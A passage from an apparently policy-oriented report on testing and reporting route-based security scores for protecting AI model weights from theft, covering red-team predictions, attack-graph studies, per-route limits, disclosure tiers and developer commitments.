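If the same local route turns up at several developers, it belongs in the next version of the core map. Assessors should state which version they used for each score, because a new version can change a developer's result, as it can with FedRAMP's fixed scores.

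## Testing the weights and reporting the result

A control's weight is a claim about how much a thief's chances change when that control fails. An assessor can test the claim by predicting the outcome of an attack and comparing the prediction with the actual outcome. Agreement between two assessors doesn't replace this test, since they could both be wrong about the same weights.

### Predictions that can turn out wrong

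Before a red team starts work, the assessor should write down the team's chance of completing each route. In the theft example, an OC3 attacker has a 12.5 percent chance on A-F-D, 10 percent on A-C-D, 5 percent each on E-D and G, and 4 percent on B-C-D. These chances are low, so a red team's failure on every route is weak evidence about the estimates. The team would fail on all five routes 74 percent of the time if the estimates were right, and 47 percent if the true chance of theft were twice as high.

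Testing steps separately reveals more than testing the whole route at once. The assessor can give the red team a working staff credential and ask it to find the extra copy, which tests step F even if the team could not have completed step A. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, developers should give red teams expanded access, and SL4 adds automated and manual attempts to exfiltrate the model weights.

A simple way to grade such predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Suppose the testers succeed at A, D and F and fail at B and C. The example's estimates for those steps score 0.19, while a guess of 0.5 for every step scores 0.25. Five results are very weak evidence, but the same comparison across several developers could show whether the estimates are better than guessing.

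Testing a control weight directly requires removing the control. The developer can build a copy of the relevant systems, put a dummy file in place of the model weights, and have testers attack it with the control on and then off. In the example, the predicted chance of theft is 14.5 percent with hardware keys on every account and 26.4 percent without them. Testers would need about 180 complete attacks on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Few human red teams could do that many. Testing step A alone takes only 15 to 20 tries on each version, because removing the keys is predicted to raise the chance of success at that step from 5 to 50 percent.

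Testing a step on its own doesn't check the map's connections between steps, so a few complete attacks are still worthwhile. Even one run that reaches the file by a route not on the map shows that the map is incomplete.

Assessors can also test the weights against past breaches. For LastPass, someone unfamiliar with the case could map the routes using only facts available before the theft, since anyone who knows how it happened will find the actual route too easily. The assessor would then check whether the map includes the engineer's home computer and whether the controls there get much weight. Known breaches are a skewed sample, however. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

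### What the studies found

The most direct test of an attack graph tool gave discouraging results. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, ran MulVAL on vulnerability scan results and network settings from eight fictitious organizations. Two teams of Swedish government security specialists then attacked the organizations' 199 machines for 48 hours, using only publicly available tools.

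| MulVAL's prediction for full control of a machine | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

MulVAL's labels did worse than random labels would have. The teams compromised 20 percent of all the machines, so random labels would have given about 20 percent in both rows.

Sommestad and Sandström traced the 34 missed takeovers to two faults. The scanner had not reported the flaws the teams used, but adding those flaws by hand corrected only seven predictions. The other 27 stayed wrong because MulVAL treats a flaw exploitable over the network as giving an attacker only limited access to the machine. When the researchers added the flaws and counted any access as a takeover, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers, but it also wrongly predicted takeovers for the vast majority of the machines the teams never took.

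The networks were unusually vulnerable and the simulated employees clicked on every link, but neither fact readily explains why "impossible" machines were taken over more often than "possible" ones. The result counts against maps that software generates from a scan without anyone checking them. It is weaker evidence against hand-checked maps, because the 34 missed takeovers came from the input and one bad rule. The researchers found it harder to explain the 74 machines that MulVAL predicted would be taken over but that the teams never took.

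Missing rules are a wider problem. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) collected the rules that 38 papers had added to MulVAL and matched all of MulVAL's rules to ATT&CK. Together, the rules covered less than a quarter of ATT&CK's techniques, and the survey concluded that MulVAL is not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk.

Other researchers have checked whether the scores calculated from a graph make sense. Idika (2010), in *Characterizing and Aggregating Attack Graph-based Security Metrics*, simulated an attacker and four other machines in three network layouts, and added flaws one at a time until each of the other machines had four. A good score should get steadily worse as flaws are added.

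- **Shortest path** stayed the same in each layout once the attacker could reach the target, however many flaws Idika added.
- **Number of paths** grew exponentially. With no firewalls, it went from 1 to 500.
- **Mean path length** rose, as if the network were becoming safer, because the new flaws created roundabout routes.
- **Mean path length divided by the number of paths** correctly ranked the layout without firewalls as the least secure, but the differences between layouts became negligible as flaws accumulated.

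The path count at least falls when a flaw is fixed, but it makes a poor control weight. In the layout with 500 paths, fixing one of the four flaws on an intermediate machine removes 100 paths, even though the attacker can still take over that machine through any of the other three flaws.

Idika's procedure for comparing two networks on three of these scores gave an answer for 99.9 percent of a million pairs of graphs. But the graphs were random, so nobody could check whether the answers were right.

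*Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) compared 18 measures based on CVSS severity scores with the time real attackers needed for 34 successful attacks in an international exercise. CVSS data alone did not accurately reflect that time. Measures that used only a system's most severe flaw did worse than those that used all of its flaws. This supports reporting a total as well as the weakest route, but only weakly, because the study covered flaws in systems rather than routes. It also included only successful attacks, so it can't show which measure predicts whether an attack succeeds.

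The evidence is thin. Sommestad and Sandström knew of no earlier test of an attack graph tool against observed attacks. None of these studies measured whether removing a heavily weighted control helps attackers more than removing a lightly weighted one, and none tested bribery or stolen drives. An assessor should treat control weights as hypotheses and place more trust in those that testers have checked at the developer being assessed.

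### Why a failed attack proves little

If a red team completes a route, the route is open to the team's class of attacker and to every stronger class, but if the team fails, the route may still be open. Sommestad and Sandström noted that another team might have compromised some of the 74 machines that MulVAL had incorrectly predicted would be compromised.

If ten independent attempts at a route all fail, each attempt's true chance of success could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

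That calculation applies only to attackers like the testers. An OC4 operation has around 100 people and a year, while a red team may have five people and a month. A red team also can't blackmail employees, threaten their families or use methods known only to a state, and it may have to stop when it finds a customer's data.

Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. *SAGE* (2021) describes a tool that builds attack graphs from intrusion alarms. When a team in its test data made several attempts at an objective, the later attempt was shorter than the first in 84.5 percent of cases. Some of the later attempts may only look shorter, because some steps trigger no alarm, but the pattern is a reason not to judge a route by one attempt.

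The assessor should therefore record how far the team got, what stopped it and how long it had. A record such as "Reached the main store in four days, then a colleague refused the request" supports a low chance at step C, but "No theft occurred" supports almost no conclusion because it leaves out these details.

### What the report should contain

For the theft example, the core of the report could fit in a short table.

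| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker and scope | OC3, one try at every route, theft of a complete copy |
| Routes still open | A-F-D (12.5%), A-C-D (10%), E-D (5%), G (5%), B-C-D (4%) |
| Weakest route | A-F-D, which uses a stolen credential and the forgotten copy |
| Overall result | 26.4% chance of theft, with a range from 6.4% (optimist) to 60.4% (pessimist) |
| Verdict | Fails, because two routes exceed the 5% limit |
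| Controls that would change the verdict | Hardware keys on every account, or a much stricter output cap |

The report also needs the date, the map version, the assessors' level of access, and a note of which estimates come from tests and which from judgment. A route counts as open unless there is evidence that a control closes one of its steps.

The 5 percent limit is invented, and no source supports a particular figure. The assessor should set the limit before calculating anything, or the developer will argue for a limit it would pass.

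### A minimum for every route

The limit on each route puts into practice RAND's warning that investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for gaps in another. If a scorecard gives each control its Shapley share as points, a developer with every control except the guards scores 82 out of 100. That score is dangerously reassuring if a thief has a 40 percent chance of walking out with a readable drive.

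With a minimum standard for each route, the developer passes only if

max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) ≤ t and R ≤ T,

where each r is the attacker's chance of completing one route, t is the limit for any single route, R is the overall chance of theft, and T is the limit for the total. The developer without guards fails because route G is at 40 percent, and good marks elsewhere can't change that.

The rule needs both limits because several small chances can add up. In the example, putting hardware keys on every account lowers A-F-D to 1.25 percent and A-C-D to 1 percent, so no route exceeds 5 percent, but the overall chance of theft is still 14.5 percent.

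The rule also shows which controls would change the result. Removing the extra copy closes the weakest route, but the developer still fails because A-C-D stays at 10 percent. Lowering the attacker's chance of success at D from 50 to 20 percent brings every route within the limit. For a developer with money for only one project, removing the copy is worthwhile but won't be enough to pass.

The verdict also depends on the estimates. With the optimist's numbers, all five routes pass. The report should state this and name the estimates that would settle the verdict, which here are the chances at A and D.

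### Three ways to misuse a score

A developer can improve its result by leaving routes off the map. Warning signs include a map with no people or buildings on it, a map that shows fewer copies of the weights than the storage records do, and a new map that is smaller than the last one although the network has grown. The assessor should draw a first version before seeing the developer's, and count any route as open if the developer won't provide evidence about it. The developer could also pay testers for each working route they find that isn't on the map.

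Publishing control weights may also lead developers to buy the heavily weighted controls and neglect the rest. If the developer in the example closed D completely but funded this by cutting the guards, raising the chance at G to 40 percent, the overall chance of theft would rise from 26.4 to 40 percent. An assessor should be suspicious if spending closely follows the published ranking, or if scores rise while red teams do as well as before. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules for AI developers can lead to box-ticking and go out of date quickly. The remedy is to recalculate the whole map after each change, apply the route limits, and test some low-ranked controls without notice.

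The last misuse is to present a score as a certified security level, for example by writing "SL3 certified" in a sales document with no date, named assessor or mention of open routes. RAND did not write its benchmarks as a compliance regime, and a route-based score relies on estimates that few people have tested. Assessors can forbid the phrase in their contracts and give the developer wording to use instead, such as "assessed against OC3 attackers in March, with two routes above the limit."

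### Who should see the map

A finished map is a guide to stealing the model weights, and the control weights make it more useful to a thief. Risk reduction divided by Birnbaum importance equals the attacker's chance of success at a step. For A, that is 0.133 ÷ 0.265, or 0.5. Publishing both measures would therefore reveal the assessor's estimate of how easy each step is. The developer needs both measures, but neither should be made public for a named developer.

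Idika had to use random attack graphs partly because real ones would have required organizations to reveal how someone could attack them, and even an outdated graph can expose private details of a network. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, developers likewise designate the details of their weight security as sensitive. But RAND argues that policymakers need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security, which they can't do if everything is secret.

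Giving each audience a different version is a reasonable compromise.

| | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker class, scope and date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict and overall range | Verdict, with the range once the developer has closed the worst routes | Yes | Yes |
| Open routes | No | Category, severity and repair deadline | Full map |
| Control weights | The method only | Ranks, as ranges | All values and estimates |
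| Tests | Who tested, for how long and with what access | Results, including failures | Full logs |

The public version is hard to verify, so its credibility depends heavily on the auditor's independence. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. They also think regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. On that view, a regulator could require a map, a named attacker and a limit for every route, and leave the control weights to assessors for now. However, broad requirements are harder to enforce.

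The auditor's copy of the map also becomes a target. Keeping it on the developer's premises and letting the regulator read it there avoids making more copies.

### What developers and the EU have committed to

Some developers have promised to choose security measures according to threats, which is a step toward weighting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out how the company would protect its Claude models. Its ASL-3 security standard gave ATT&CK as an example of good practice for working out how threats, sensitive assets and attack vectors relate. That supports labeling a map with ATT&CK techniques but doesn't settle how much weight each control should get.

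Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy v3* describes the original approach as if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including ones against the theft of model weights. In May 2025, the company published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which reports how it implemented one such set of safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, is organized around a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with sections on redactions and external reviewers' access. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, has the same main parts. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A route-based result would fit well in a Risk Report, with the full map shared only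 with the reviewers.

Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to state which attackers their security should stop. An assessor can start from either, because each control's weight depends on the attacker. But two developers could name the same attacker and still disagree about whether a missing guard matters more than a missing hardware key.

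### When to draw a new map

A map describes one developer at one time. These events should trigger a new one, or at least a check of the affected routes:

- The developer trains a more capable model, which may attract a stronger class of attacker.
- A copy of the model weights goes somewhere new, such as a customer's building or another data center.
- Someone connects two networks that were separate, or several controls start to rely on the same login system.
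- The developer raises the output cap, or a new compression method shrinks the file a thief would need.
- The developer changes an important supplier or loses much of its security team.
- A red team, an employee or a real intruder finds a route that isn't on the map.
- Researchers publish a new kind of attack, or show that an AI system can complete a chain of steps that used to need skilled people.
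- A year passes without any of these.

When only the estimates for existing steps change, the assessor only needs to recalculate the score. A new copy of the weights or a new connection can create routes, so the assessor has to revisit the map. The developer should stop quoting the old score until that work is done.
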